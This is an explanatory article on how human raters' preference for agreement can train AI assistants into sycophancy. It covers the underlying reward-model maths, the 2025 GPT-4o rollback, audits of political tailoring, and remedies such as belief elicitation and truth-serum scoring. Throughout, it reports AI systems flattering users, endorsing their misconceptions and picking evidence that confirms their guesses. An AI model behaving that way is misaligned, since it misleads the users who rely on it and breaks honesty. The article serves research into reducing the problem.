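People don't always reward agreement. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026), 224 Americans each discussed self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Two versions adopted the participant's opinion once it was stated, and the other two kept giving both pros and cons. In each pair, one version was warm and complimentary and the other was neutral. The design therefore separates agreement from tone, and compares agreeing answers with balanced ones instead of opposing ones.

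Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale, answering questions such as whether it was pretending in order to please them.

| Chatbot's tone | Agreed with the user | Gave both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. Sun and Wang's analysis suggests that these changes in authenticity moved people's trust in the same direction. Among people who talked to the complimentary, agreeing version, 26 wrote that it seemed too agreeable, and one compared it to a "yes man".

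The result fits the idea that people discount agreement when they suspect a motive, but the evidence isn't very strong. The effect on authenticity was only just significant (*p* = 0.033), and the effect on trust is indirect, because it depends on a statistical model in which authenticity comes before trust. People also barely noticed the difference in tone that the result depends on, rating the complimentary versions 4.97 for being complimentary and the neutral versions 4.81.

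Sun and Wang also found that agreeing answers irritated people less than balanced ones, whatever the tone. People who were less irritated tended to report higher cognitive trust, measured by whether the chatbot seemed reliable, informed and expert, which is fairly close to asking about accuracy. So agreement may raise accuracy scores by irritating people less and lower them by making people suspicious. Praise may affect which effect is stronger.

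One man who talked to the neutral, agreeing version came close to stating naive realism. He noticed that the chatbot agreed with him but didn't think this was because of its programming, explaining, "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars". Someone who thinks this way can recognise agreement and still count it in the chatbot's favour, since a competent adviser should agree with good points.

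### What people mean by helpful

Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval, whereas *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* compares it with neutrality. In one of its studies, 391 people discussed a personal problem with an agreeing or a neutral version of GPT-4o and then rated four kinds of support. The table gives the differences in ratings between the two versions, in standard deviations (*d*).

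| Kind of support | Advantage of the agreeing chatbot |
|---|---|
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.73 |
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.54 |
| Certainty (confidence about what to do next) | 0.39 |
| Informational (practical advice, new perspectives) | 0.07 (not significant) |

People felt better and surer of themselves, but didn't think they had received better information. Yet when other participants used the chatbots for three weeks and rated how helpful each conversation was, they consistently scored the agreeing chatbot above the neutral and challenging ones. They apparently counted being understood as helpful, as well as being informed. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone upset about a friendship may want comfort more than advice and can honestly say that a comforting reply helped.

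The same pattern appeared when 500 people tried all three chatbots, without labels, and chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the agreeing chatbot. They were more likely than others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it had given the most objective advice. So at least some people saw a chatbot that disagreed with them as objective, and many of the rest may have chosen for comfort, without believing their chatbot was more accurate.

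All of this concerned personal problems, where the user is the main source of facts and nobody can easily check the advice. A user who asks whether gun laws reduce deaths needs less emotional support, so agreement may raise the helpfulness score she gives by less, unless she wants material for an argument.

### Comparing accuracy, helpfulness and neutrality

The evidence that people score agreeing answers higher is strongest for neutrality, at least when they are judging their own conversations. Rathje and colleagues' participants saw the chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and the one that challenged them as highly biased, and Hube and colleagues found that people's opinions affected their labels even in a task that was entirely about neutral wording. The effect has limits, since Democrats in Westwood and colleagues' study could see that answers leaned their way, and the people who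 chose the challenging chatbot often did so for its objectivity. Still, a difference in neutrality scores is the hardest to justify, because a reader's agreement doesn't make an answer more balanced.

The evidence on accuracy is good but mostly indirect. The death-penalty experiments used summaries of research, and researchers studying chatbots have usually asked about trust. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the flattering adviser as more capable, and Naveed and Fain's trusted the objective persona's information and reasoning less than the default's. Neither team gave participants two equally accurate answers on opposite sides of a factual question and asked which was more accurate. The fact-checking labels come closest to such a test, and they showed only a slight trend. Raters probably favour agreeing answers when they score accuracy, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

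The evidence on helpfulness is the most mixed. Agreement raised overall ratings of helpfulness when people talked about personal problems, but it made no significant difference to ratings of information or to how helpful the students found their chatbots. Even a clear effect would be hard to interpret, because agreement can help some users. Before calling a high helpfulness score biased, a researcher needs to know what the user was trying to do and whether the answer worked, as the machine-learning study did.

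### One impression or several

A rater could also base every score on a single overall impression of an answer, which psychologists call a halo effect. A supporter of gun control might enjoy reading an answer that agrees with her, and so give it higher scores for accuracy, helpfulness and neutrality without any particular belief about its facts or balance.

In Cheng and colleagues' study, people who discussed their own conflicts rated the sycophantic chatbot higher on quality, capability and integrity, by almost the same amount on each. These are different things, and there is no obvious reason why siding with someone in a quarrel should improve them all equally, unless people were mostly reporting how much they liked the chatbot.

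A single overall impression doesn't explain other results. The agreeing chatbot's large advantage in esteem support didn't carry over to information, though it should have if people had rated the chatbot on liking alone. The students gave the less sycophantic chatbot more credit for alternative ideas but not for reliability. People seem able to rate qualities separately when a question is about something specific, such as whether they heard any new perspectives. Broad questions about quality or helpfulness probably leave more room for a general impression.

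A halo effect and naive realism could both be at work, since an agreeing answer may make a good impression partly because it sounds true. But their predictions differ when an answer's pleasantness is separated from its agreement with the rater. If liking an answer is all that raises its accuracy score, a compliment on how the rater phrased her question should raise the score as much as agreement does, provided she enjoys both equally. Under naive realism, a curt answer that agrees with her should still seem more accurate and more neutral than a charming one that doesn't.

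Sun and Wang's experiment gives some support to the second prediction. Their neutral chatbot offered no praise, yet people found it more authentic when it agreed with them. Rehani and colleagues found that readers trusted a chatbot less when it grovelled, which also suggests that being nice isn't enough to gain trust. But Sun and Wang's finding concerns authenticity rather than accuracy, and Rehani and colleagues' readers were judging strangers' conversations.

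Asking raters for three separate scores would help a developer only if the raters judge the three qualities separately. If one impression drives all three scores, they will match and look like independent confirmation. A preference label contains no separate scores, so a developer can't detect the problem from it.

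## How biased scores can teach an assistant to agree

Suppose the gun-control supporter and many other raters each give higher scores to answers they agree with. Whether this teaches an assistant to agree with its users depends on who the raters are and whether the prompts reveal what the user thinks.

### A rater's choice as a formula

Developers commonly train reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns comparisons between pairs into scores. The further one answer's score is above another's, the more likely people are to prefer it. To include bias, we can split each score into the answer's quality and its agreement with the rater:

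P(A over B) = σ[(*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>B</sub>) + *b*(*a*<sub>A</sub> − *a*<sub>B</sub>)]

- P(A over B) is the probability that the rater prefers answer A to answer B.
- *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>B</sub> are the quality of each answer, leaving the rater's opinions aside.
- *a*<sub>A</sub> and *a*<sub>B</sub> are 1 for an answer that agrees with the rater's own view and 0 for one that doesn't.
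- *b* is how much agreement is worth to the rater, in the same units as quality. An unbiased rater has a *b* of 0.
- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*t*</sup>), which turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50%, and larger numbers into higher probabilities.

Suppose *b* is 0.8, an invented figure, and the two answers about guns are equally good. Then 69% of the time, a rater picks the answer she agrees with, since σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69.

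If the prompt contains only the question of whether stricter gun laws reduce deaths, half the raters support gun control and half oppose it, supporters choose the answer favouring gun control 69% of the time and opponents choose it 31% of the time. That answer therefore wins 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.31 = 50% of comparisons. Every rater is biased, but the biases cancel out, so the reward model learns nothing from them.

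If 70% of the raters support gun control, the same answer wins 0.7 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 0.31 = 58% of comparisons. The reward model then learns to favour gun control whoever is asking, which is a political slant rather than sycophancy.

Now suppose the raters are users who stated their own view in the prompt. Supporters of gun control pick the answer in favour of it 69% of the time, and opponents pick the answer against it 69% of the time. The number of raters on each side no longer matters. The reward model is trained on examples in which the preferred answer changes with the user's view, and the simplest rule that fits most of them is to agree with the user.

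Annotators who judge other people's prompts are biased towards their own view rather than the user's. An annotator who rejects the user's view picks the answer that agrees with the user only 31% of the time, so her ratings discourage sycophancy. If 70% of annotators support gun control, the answer that agrees with the user wins 58% of comparisons when the user supports it and 42% when the user opposes it, so the reward model again learns a slant, in this case towards gun control.

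This slant can look like a difference in quality. When supporters of gun control with a *b* of 0.8 compare two equally good answers, their labels look the same as those of unbiased raters comparing answers that differ in quality by 0.8. If *b* were 3, two supporters would give the same label to 91% of such pairs, while a supporter and an opponent would do so for only 9%. A developer who takes agreement between raters as a sign of good data would therefore think a group made up only of supporters had produced very good data. If most raters were supporters and she removed those who often disagreed with the majority, she would remove the opponents. The remaining raters may not warn her, since false consensus can keep them from noticing that a question is disputed.

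### From a small preference to a strong habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically what training does with a biased reward. In the ideal case, a trained assistant gives each answer with a probability proportional to

(its probability before training) × e<sup>β × reward</sup>

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a model starts out agreeing with users half the time, and the reward model scores agreeing answers 0.8 higher, as it would after learning from users who rated replies to their own opinions. The model will agree 69% of the time if β is 1, 92% if β is 3 and 98% if β is 5. Raters who prefer agreement about two-thirds of the time can therefore produce an assistant that agrees almost always.

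The effect also depends on how often the model endorsed a particular false claim to begin with. If it did so in only 0.01% of answers, a β of 5 would raise that to about 0.5%. Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect almost disappears when a model is already confident of the right answer, whatever the user believes.

Quality can outweigh bias. Suppose a correction scores 1 higher than an agreeing answer on quality, but raters' bias adds 0.8 to the agreeing answer's score. The agreeing answer's reward is then 0.2 lower, so training makes the assistant agree less, even though the agreeing answer still wins 45% of comparisons.

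According to Shapira and colleagues, training may not teach a model to agree even if raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. At least when training changes the model only slightly, the effect depends on the average difference in reward between agreeing and correcting answers, so a few heavy defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose a model can give one correction or ten agreeing answers. Nine of the ten beat the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. The nine each score 0.41 above the correction and the tenth scores 4.6 below it, so on average the agreeing answers score slightly lower.

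Gentle training would then reduce agreement a little, but harder training would increase it, because the model would stop giving the grovelling answer and keep giving the other nine. If it began by giving the correction half the time and split the other half evenly among the agreeing answers, a β of 5 would make it agree about 87% of the time. So raters who dislike obvious flattery, as Rehani and colleagues' readers did, might teach an assistant to agree more subtly.

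Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored each answer with the reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average than the corrections.

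They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement with the mistake more common on prompts where the reward favoured the mistake, but less common on the majority of prompts, where it favoured the truth.

The experiment started with finished reward models, so it can't show which raters were biased, or why. Shapira and colleagues suggest that some raters may favour answers that match their own beliefs, which would reward a user's misconception whenever the rater shares it. They therefore predict that an assistant will become more sycophantic if the people who write the prompts also rate the answers than if separate raters do. They haven't tested this conjecture.

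### What raters rewarded in existing data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) carried out the first large analysis of real preference labels, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to make its assistant more helpful. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, including which was more truthful, which was more polite and which agreed better with the user's views. The researchers then fitted a formula much like the one above, with a separate weight for each feature, to predict which answer people had preferred.

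The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of people's choices, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Other things being equal, a single feature changed the probability that people preferred an answer by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest features, though an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis.

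Truthful answers also scored higher, so when a user was wrong, an answer that agreed with her gained from matching her views but lost from being false.

An increase from 50% to 56% corresponds to a *b* of about 0.24, much less than the 0.8 in the example. It could still have a large effect after training. With a β of 5, a reward gap of 0.24 would raise a model's rate of agreement from 50% to 77%, if nothing else in the reward opposed it.

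Sharma and colleagues measured whether answers matched the user's views, not the rater's. The crowd workers who made the dataset chatted with a model and chose between its replies, so the views in the prompts were probably often their own. But nobody recorded what the workers believed, and some may have invented opinions to have something to talk about.

Sharma and colleagues came closer to testing the raters' own beliefs with a set of 266 common misconceptions. They showed crowd workers a message from a user who believed one of the misconceptions, a convincing answer that agreed, and another that explained the mistake. The workers had no internet access and hadn't written the message. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to spot.

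One of the hardest misconceptions was that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. A worker who chose the false answer may have already believed it, or she may have had no idea and found it more persuasive, especially since the researchers had used a reward model to pick it from 4,096 attempts. To distinguish these cases, the researchers would have had to ask workers about their beliefs beforehand.

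The reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, also scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored it above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

Although this reward model sometimes prefers agreement, optimizing for it didn't make every kind of sycophancy worse. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise writing because the user liked it, and to repeat a user's mistake about who had written a poem. But when the researchers had another model write up to 32 answers and used the reward model to pick the best, the chosen answers were less likely than before to repeat such mistakes or to change to match a user's suggestion.

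These results concern mistakes that someone can check. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead studied personal advice, where an assistant can protect a user's self-image without saying that she is right. Their framework, ELEPHANT, uses the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. They compared replies from eight language models with people's replies to 3,027 requests for advice.

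| What the reply did | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Comforted the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Used indirect or hedged language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggested only ways to cope, not ways to change the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 90% | 60% |

When the researchers applied their measures to preference datasets, they found that the labels implicitly reward socially sycophantic replies. This suggests that the pattern in Sharma and colleagues' data isn't limited to explicit beliefs.

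It is weaker evidence for naive realism, however, because a rater can prefer a comforting or hedged reply without having any opinion on the user's problem. Accepting the user's framing does resemble agreeing with her view, and a rater who shares that framing may not notice that the reply has accepted it.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of user feedback going wrong is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. In training, OpenAI combines several reward signals and gives each a weight.

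The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift.

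Changing the weights of the signals used in training can make it encourage agreement, even if the signals themselves and the users' bias stay the same. As an invented example, suppose the primary signal scores an agreeing but misleading reply 0.5 below an honest one, while users' clicks score it 0.8 above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and clicks have the rest, the agreeing reply scores 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.8 = −0.24 relative to the honest one, so training discourages it. If the primary signal has only 60% of the weight, the agreeing reply scores 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 0.8 = +0.02, so training encourages it.

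OpenAI didn't catch the problem before the launch. The model did well on the company's standard evaluations, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive response. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users wasn't an independent check, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If users reward agreement when they train an assistant, they will probably reward it again when they test one. The expert testers may have noticed more because they considered both whether the model behaved well and whether they liked its replies.

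In its first statement about the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This explanation fits the formula's prediction for people who rate replies to their own opinions. But OpenAI was reviewing its own mistake, and its explanation doesn't separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes. Users may also have been rewarding praise and comfort more than agreement with their views.

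### Do assistants match a user's politics?

If training has taught assistants to agree with whoever is asking, their political answers should change with the user's politics. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested this on six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked the models 500 survey questions that divide Democrats and Republicans especially sharply, and compared the answers with those of each party's supporters. In some prompts, the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican before asking for the model's own view.

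| Who was asking | Share of questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No information | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The models apparently leaned left and also tended to adapt to the user. A left-leaning rater pool could produce the lean, and users who rate replies to their own opinions could produce the adaptation, though both could have other causes.

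On the paper's main measure, the models' answers moved about eight times as far for the Republican as for the Democrat. One reason may be that they were already close to the Democratic answers and had little room to move closer. Törnberg and Schimmel also suspect that models don't treat a prompt with no information about the user as neutral. When they asked the models to describe the person asking, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. The models also predicted that this person would want the Democratic answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for the progressive Democrat and 19% for the conservative Republican.

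Törnberg and Schimmel point out that the models that slanted furthest left moved furthest right for the Republican, with a correlation of 0.80. They argue that a model with fixed left-wing views should have been harder to move. But there were only six models, and if they all give a Republican similar answers, the ones that start further left must move further, whatever the reason.

A user's opinion can differ from her party's, as when a Republican supports stricter gun laws. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the two. They asked 13 models to comment on short news items about 450 policy dilemmas. Some prompts included a first-person opinion with no clue about who held it, and others described the user's political type but included no opinion on the issue. Three language models scored the replies from −10 (far left) to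 10 (far right).

All 13 models moved towards the position they associated with the user's political type. Most also moved towards stated opinions, but by very different amounts. The difference between replies to right-wing and left-wing opinions was 10.3 points for Llama-3.3-70B and 1.1 points for Qwen3-32B. Kimi-K2.5 moved away from stated opinions, giving replies 5.2 points further left when the opinion was right-wing than when it was left-wing.

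The models that responded most to the user's political type tended to respond least to the user's stated opinion, with a rank correlation of −0.76. If training had simply taught models to agree with the user, those that responded more to one should also have responded more to the other. A model can agree with a stated opinion without guessing, but to respond to a political label it has to infer what people with that label think. It may have learned this from ordinary text long before anyone rated its answers. When users described as committed conservatives gave a left-wing opinion, two of the models moved about 7 points to the right, away from what the user had said.

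The prompts may have encouraged some of this, because they told the model it was writing for a user with a certain background, which could reasonably be taken as a request to tailor the reply. The exact scores are also uncertain, since the language models' ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63) in a check of 100 replies.

Fu and colleagues' judges also found that some replies were one-sided because they left out one side's facts. This happened in 9% of replies when the model had no information about the user, 20% when it had the user's political type, and 28% when it had the user's opinion. Users are unlikely to notice such omissions, as with the chatbots that gave one-sided facts in Rathje and colleagues' experiments.

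Both papers show that models adapt to users' politics, but neither examined the models' training data, so they can't show whether biased raters are the cause.

### Other reasons an assistant might agree

An assistant could learn to agree with users even if no rater were biased. Suppose users are right about 80% of their claims and raters always prefer the correct answer. The agreeing answer will then win 80% of the time. A reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones would learn that agreement is worth ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, which is more than the 0.8 it learned from biased raters.

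This shortcut does harm in the 20% of cases where the user is wrong. The problem should be worst on subjects where the reward model is least able to detect false claims, because a model that can detect them doesn't need the shortcut. The shortcut could also have affected Sharma and colleagues' results. They used GPT-4's judgments to adjust for truthfulness, so if GPT-4 missed some errors, part of the apparent reward for agreement could have been a reward for being right.

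Shapira and colleagues also suggest that a rater who doesn't share a user's belief may still favour a reply that agrees with it, to support the user or save her from embarrassment. In the formula, agreement would then mean agreement with the user, even for raters who reject her view. Their scores would no longer counteract sycophancy, so hiring raters from both sides of an issue wouldn't help.

Some sycophancy begins before a model is trained on anyone's ratings. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning, so pretraining and fine-tuning on example replies probably contributed. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, suggest that a model may treat a request for help with an idea as a request for evidence supporting it. They also note that language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text,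 and that examples supporting the user's idea may fit better with what the user has just written.

Preference training still seems to make a difference. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before it. But training amplifies a reward for agreement in the same way whether the reward came from naive realism, kindness or users who are usually right, so the increase can't show how much each contributed.

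The formula suggests a way to test this. If raters favour their own views, third-party annotators should reward agreement with the user when they share her opinion and penalise it when they don't. If they are being kind, they should reward it in both cases. If they reward only accuracy, they should reward agreement when the user is right, whether or not they share her opinion.

### A possible feedback loop

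An assistant might also make its raters more biased. A user who rates a reply at the end of a conversation may have become more certain of her view because of that conversation.

Batista and Griffiths explain how this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly well. Suppose a user is trying to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. She thinks "even numbers that go up by 2" and "any even numbers" are equally likely. She tells a chatbot her guess is the first, and it offers 8, 10, 12 as another example. Far fewer sequences fit the first rule, so if the chatbot had picked its example at random, this one might be 10 times as likely under that rule. She should then be about 91% sure of her guess, and about 99% sure after another such example.

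But the chatbot picked examples that fit her guess, so she can't use them to work out which rule is right. If the true rule is "any even numbers", random examples would soon have included a sequence like 2, 8, 14, which would have ruled out her guess. She can make this mistake without being biased, just by assuming that the chatbot's examples are an impartial sample. That assumption may come easily to someone who already believes the facts are on her side.

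Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, who tried to discover the rule by talking to GPT-5.1. The rule was that all the numbers had to be even. People saw three sequences, and after each one they guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The table compares four of the five versions of the chatbot.

| Sequences the chatbot gave | People who found the rule | Change in confidence |
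|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| The chatbot's own choice, without instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who talked to the ordinary chatbot became slightly surer of themselves, although hardly any of them found the rule. Those who saw random sequences found it five times as often and lost a great deal of confidence, mostly with good reason. (More of them also dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, but probably not enough to explain so large a difference.)

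The fifth version had instructions to praise people's thinking enthusiastically but none about which sequences to give, and 11.8% of its users found the rule, no worse than users of the ordinary chatbot. The choice of evidence, rather than the praise, seems to have made people less likely to find the rule. Similarly, in Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, one-sided facts rather than validation made attitudes more extreme.

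This greater certainty could affect ratings. In the earlier example about judging sources, a rater who was 60% sure of her view gave a source a 0.08 higher probability of being reliable if it agreed with her than if it didn't. If a conversation raises her certainty by 5 points to 65%, about the increase the ordinary chatbot produced, the gap grows by half, to 0.12. If her ratings help train the next version of the assistant, that version will agree with its users slightly more and may make them even more certain.

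Researchers have tested only the first part of this loop. Batista and Griffiths didn't ask people to rate the chatbot. Rathje and colleagues' participants became more certain and also saw the agreeing chatbot as unbiased, but the experiments didn't show that one caused the other. A number puzzle has much lower stakes than an argument about guns, and Batista and Griffiths say that firmly held political beliefs might be harder to shift. A developer can interrupt the loop at any point by giving users' ratings less weight. OpenAI broke it within days by withdrawing the GPT-4o update.

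## How rating tasks can detect and reduce the bias

Telling raters to be objective may do little to stop them favouring their own opinions. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared an instruction like this with a more specific one in *Considering the opposite*. They returned to biased assimilation, which Lord and Lepper had shown with Ross in the death-penalty experiment. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves whether they would have judged the same study differently if it had pointed the other way. Asking about the opposite result reduced the bias, while telling people to be unbiased had little effect. Another experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, gave a similar result, though the two experiments had only 150 participants.

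Naive realism suggests why telling raters to be objective fails. A rater who already believes she is objective sees nothing to change. Asking her about the opposite result makes her judge a second, imaginary answer and compare the two judgements, so she doesn't have to look inward for a bias she is unlikely to find.

Guidelines for the gun question could therefore ask, "Would you give this answer the same neutrality score if it cited the same number of studies for the opposite conclusion?" A rater could still say yes without imagining the opposite answer. That would be harder if she had to write down a reason her score might be wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that experts relied less on a number someone had suggested to them if they first listed arguments against it, though that is a different bias. Writing out reasons would also slow raters down, so a developer might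 ask for them only on contested topics.

### Asking what other people would say

Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju also tested remedies for bias in their 2019 study of workers who labelled statements as neutral or opinionated. For example, they asked workers how others would label a statement, or reminded them of their own possible bias. They concluded that developers can reduce this kind of bias and get better data.

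Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024), in *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, measured what happens when people label on behalf of others. They showed 1,590 Democrats and Republicans short statements on subjects such as abortion and gun control. Participants rated from 0 to 1 whether each statement was an argument, regardless of whether they agreed with it. They then guessed how other participants had answered on average. The table gives the median answers from the larger of two experiments.

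| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic arguments, own judgement | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Democratic arguments, guess about others | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Republican arguments, own judgement | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Republican arguments, guess about others | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The gap between the parties almost disappeared, but the guesses could still be wrong. If everyone had answered 0.5 every time, there would have been no gap, but the labels would have been useless. For the Democratic arguments, people's own judgements averaged about 0.67, while their guesses about others averaged less than 0.6. In the second experiment, participants guessed separately for each party and exaggerated how partisan Republicans' answers were on both kinds of argument.

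The guesses were still useful when fewer than 19 people rated each statement, because the average of their guesses was then closer to the whole group's judgement than the average of their own judgements. If everyone came from one party, this held for up to about 40 people. Jakobsen and colleagues say that one to five people usually label each item, so a developer might well gain from asking for guesses.

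This method may not work if raters project their own views onto others. It seems to have worked here partly because Jakobsen and colleagues told participants that half of the others were Democrats and half were Republicans. A rater asked about "most users" gets no such figure, and she may still pick the answer she agrees with if she gives her own view too much weight. Developers should therefore describe the group that raters are judging for. Paying for accuracy probably won't help much, since a bonus for good guesses made no noteworthy difference in this study.

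The other remedy is to remind people of their bias, but the bias blind spot can make this less effective. Pronin and her co-authors found that people who read about a bias mostly still thought it didn't apply to them. A record of their own ratings might be more convincing. A developer could use Hube and colleagues' way of measuring bias to show each rater a result like "you called your own side's answer more neutral in 16 of 20 matched pairs". Some raters might then overcorrect and rate their own side's answers too low.

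### The surprisingly popular answer

Raters' guesses about each other can also help find the right answer when most raters are wrong. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose asking everyone for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more support than people predicted.

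Suppose 65% of raters call an answer about gun laws accurate, but the average prediction among all raters was 80%. "Not accurate" wins even though only 35% of raters chose it, because that is 15 points more than they predicted.

Raters who approve of an answer can reasonably predict more approval from others than raters who don't. Suppose raters know from experience that 90% of them approve of an accurate answer and 65% approve of one with a subtle error. Before judging an answer, they think it is twice as likely to be accurate as to have an error. By Bayes' rule, a rater who finds no fault should then predict 83% approval, and one who finds a fault should predict 74%. Both predictions lie between 65% and 90% because neither rater is certain which kind of answer it is. If 65% of raters find no fault, the average prediction is 80%, but the actual approval rate shows that the answer has an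 error.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It did best on questions about whether a city is the capital of its US state, where it made 48% fewer errors. Many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania because it is large and famous, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg expect most others to say Philadelphia.

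The improvement was only 14% on general-knowledge questions, the only set answered by workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. These workers predicted a fairly even split, between 40% and 60%, on 81% of the questions, compared with 22% in the other studies. When predictions are all near 50%, the rule usually agrees with the majority. This is probably the most relevant result, since many AI raters are also crowd workers.

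The false consensus effect can also stop the rule from working. Suppose both camps in the gun example think that 80% of raters agree with them. The raters who call the answer accurate predict 80% approval and the others predict 20%, so the average prediction is 0.65 × 80 + 0.35 × 20 = 59%. Actual approval is 65%, so "accurate" is now the surprisingly popular answer. Even if both camps expected 100% agreement, the average prediction would only reach 65%. The rule can pick the minority's answer only if the minority expects less agreement than the majority does, as the people who knew about Harrisburg did.

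The rule also works only if somebody knows the truth. Seung told PsyPost that the method assumes specialised information exists, but makes no assumption about who has it. If an answer leaves out four important studies and no rater has heard of them, no calculation with their votes will reveal the omission. And a minority that expects to be outnumbered isn't always well informed. If 35% of raters rejected a true statement for partisan reasons, while everyone expected only 20% to reject it, the rule would produce the answer "false".

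Some questions have no true answer. In Sherman and colleagues' study, support for the affirmative action proposal was surprisingly popular by a wide margin, but this shows only that the students had misjudged each other, not whether the proposal was good. The same applies to asking which of two answers is more helpful when raters want different things.

### Paying people to be honest

Prelec had introduced the idea behind this rule in an earlier method, the Bayesian truth serum. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, wanted to get honest answers to questions that nobody can check. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, then earns points for both. The points for the answer are

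log(share of people who gave it / average share that people predicted).

The average here is a geometric mean. If every rater in the gun example predicted that 80% would say "accurate", those who said "accurate" would each get ln(0.65/0.80) = −0.21, and those who said "not accurate" would get ln(0.35/0.20) = +0.56. Raters also earn points for accurate predictions.

Answering honestly is the best strategy because a person's own opinion is evidence about other people's. In the earlier urn example, someone who draws a blue chip should expect 67% of people to have blue chips. She should also expect people with blue chips to predict 67% blue and people with red chips to predict 33%, for an average of about 56%. So she expects blue to be more common than people predict, and she does best by truthfully reporting blue. Someone who draws red should reason the same way about red. The method therefore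 relies on the sensible part of the false consensus effect, which is treating one's own opinion as evidence about others' opinions.

This makes it a remedy for deliberate partisan scoring rather than for naive realism. A rater who knows that two answers are equally good but marks her side's answer higher could lose points, while one who sincerely thinks her side's answer is more accurate can say so and expect to do well. The theory also assumes a large group, but only a few people may label each comparison. Later researchers developed versions for small groups.

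Developers of language models have started to use the truth serum without human raters. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) had a model answer each true-or-false question many times after a user had stated a view. In each response, the model also predicted how its other responses would turn out, and training rewarded the responses using the truth serum's formula. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure from the user 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Two methods that train on known right answers did about as well with less computation.

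That result about sycophancy is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about biased raters because no people rated anything. The reward also depends on the model's existing beliefs, which may be wrong. Mytsyk and colleagues compared four such formulas on one dataset and suspect that extra reward for rarer answers produces most of the effect, though they call this a conjecture because the comparison was so small. No published work seems to have applied the truth serum or the surprisingly popular rule to people's preference labels for AI answers.

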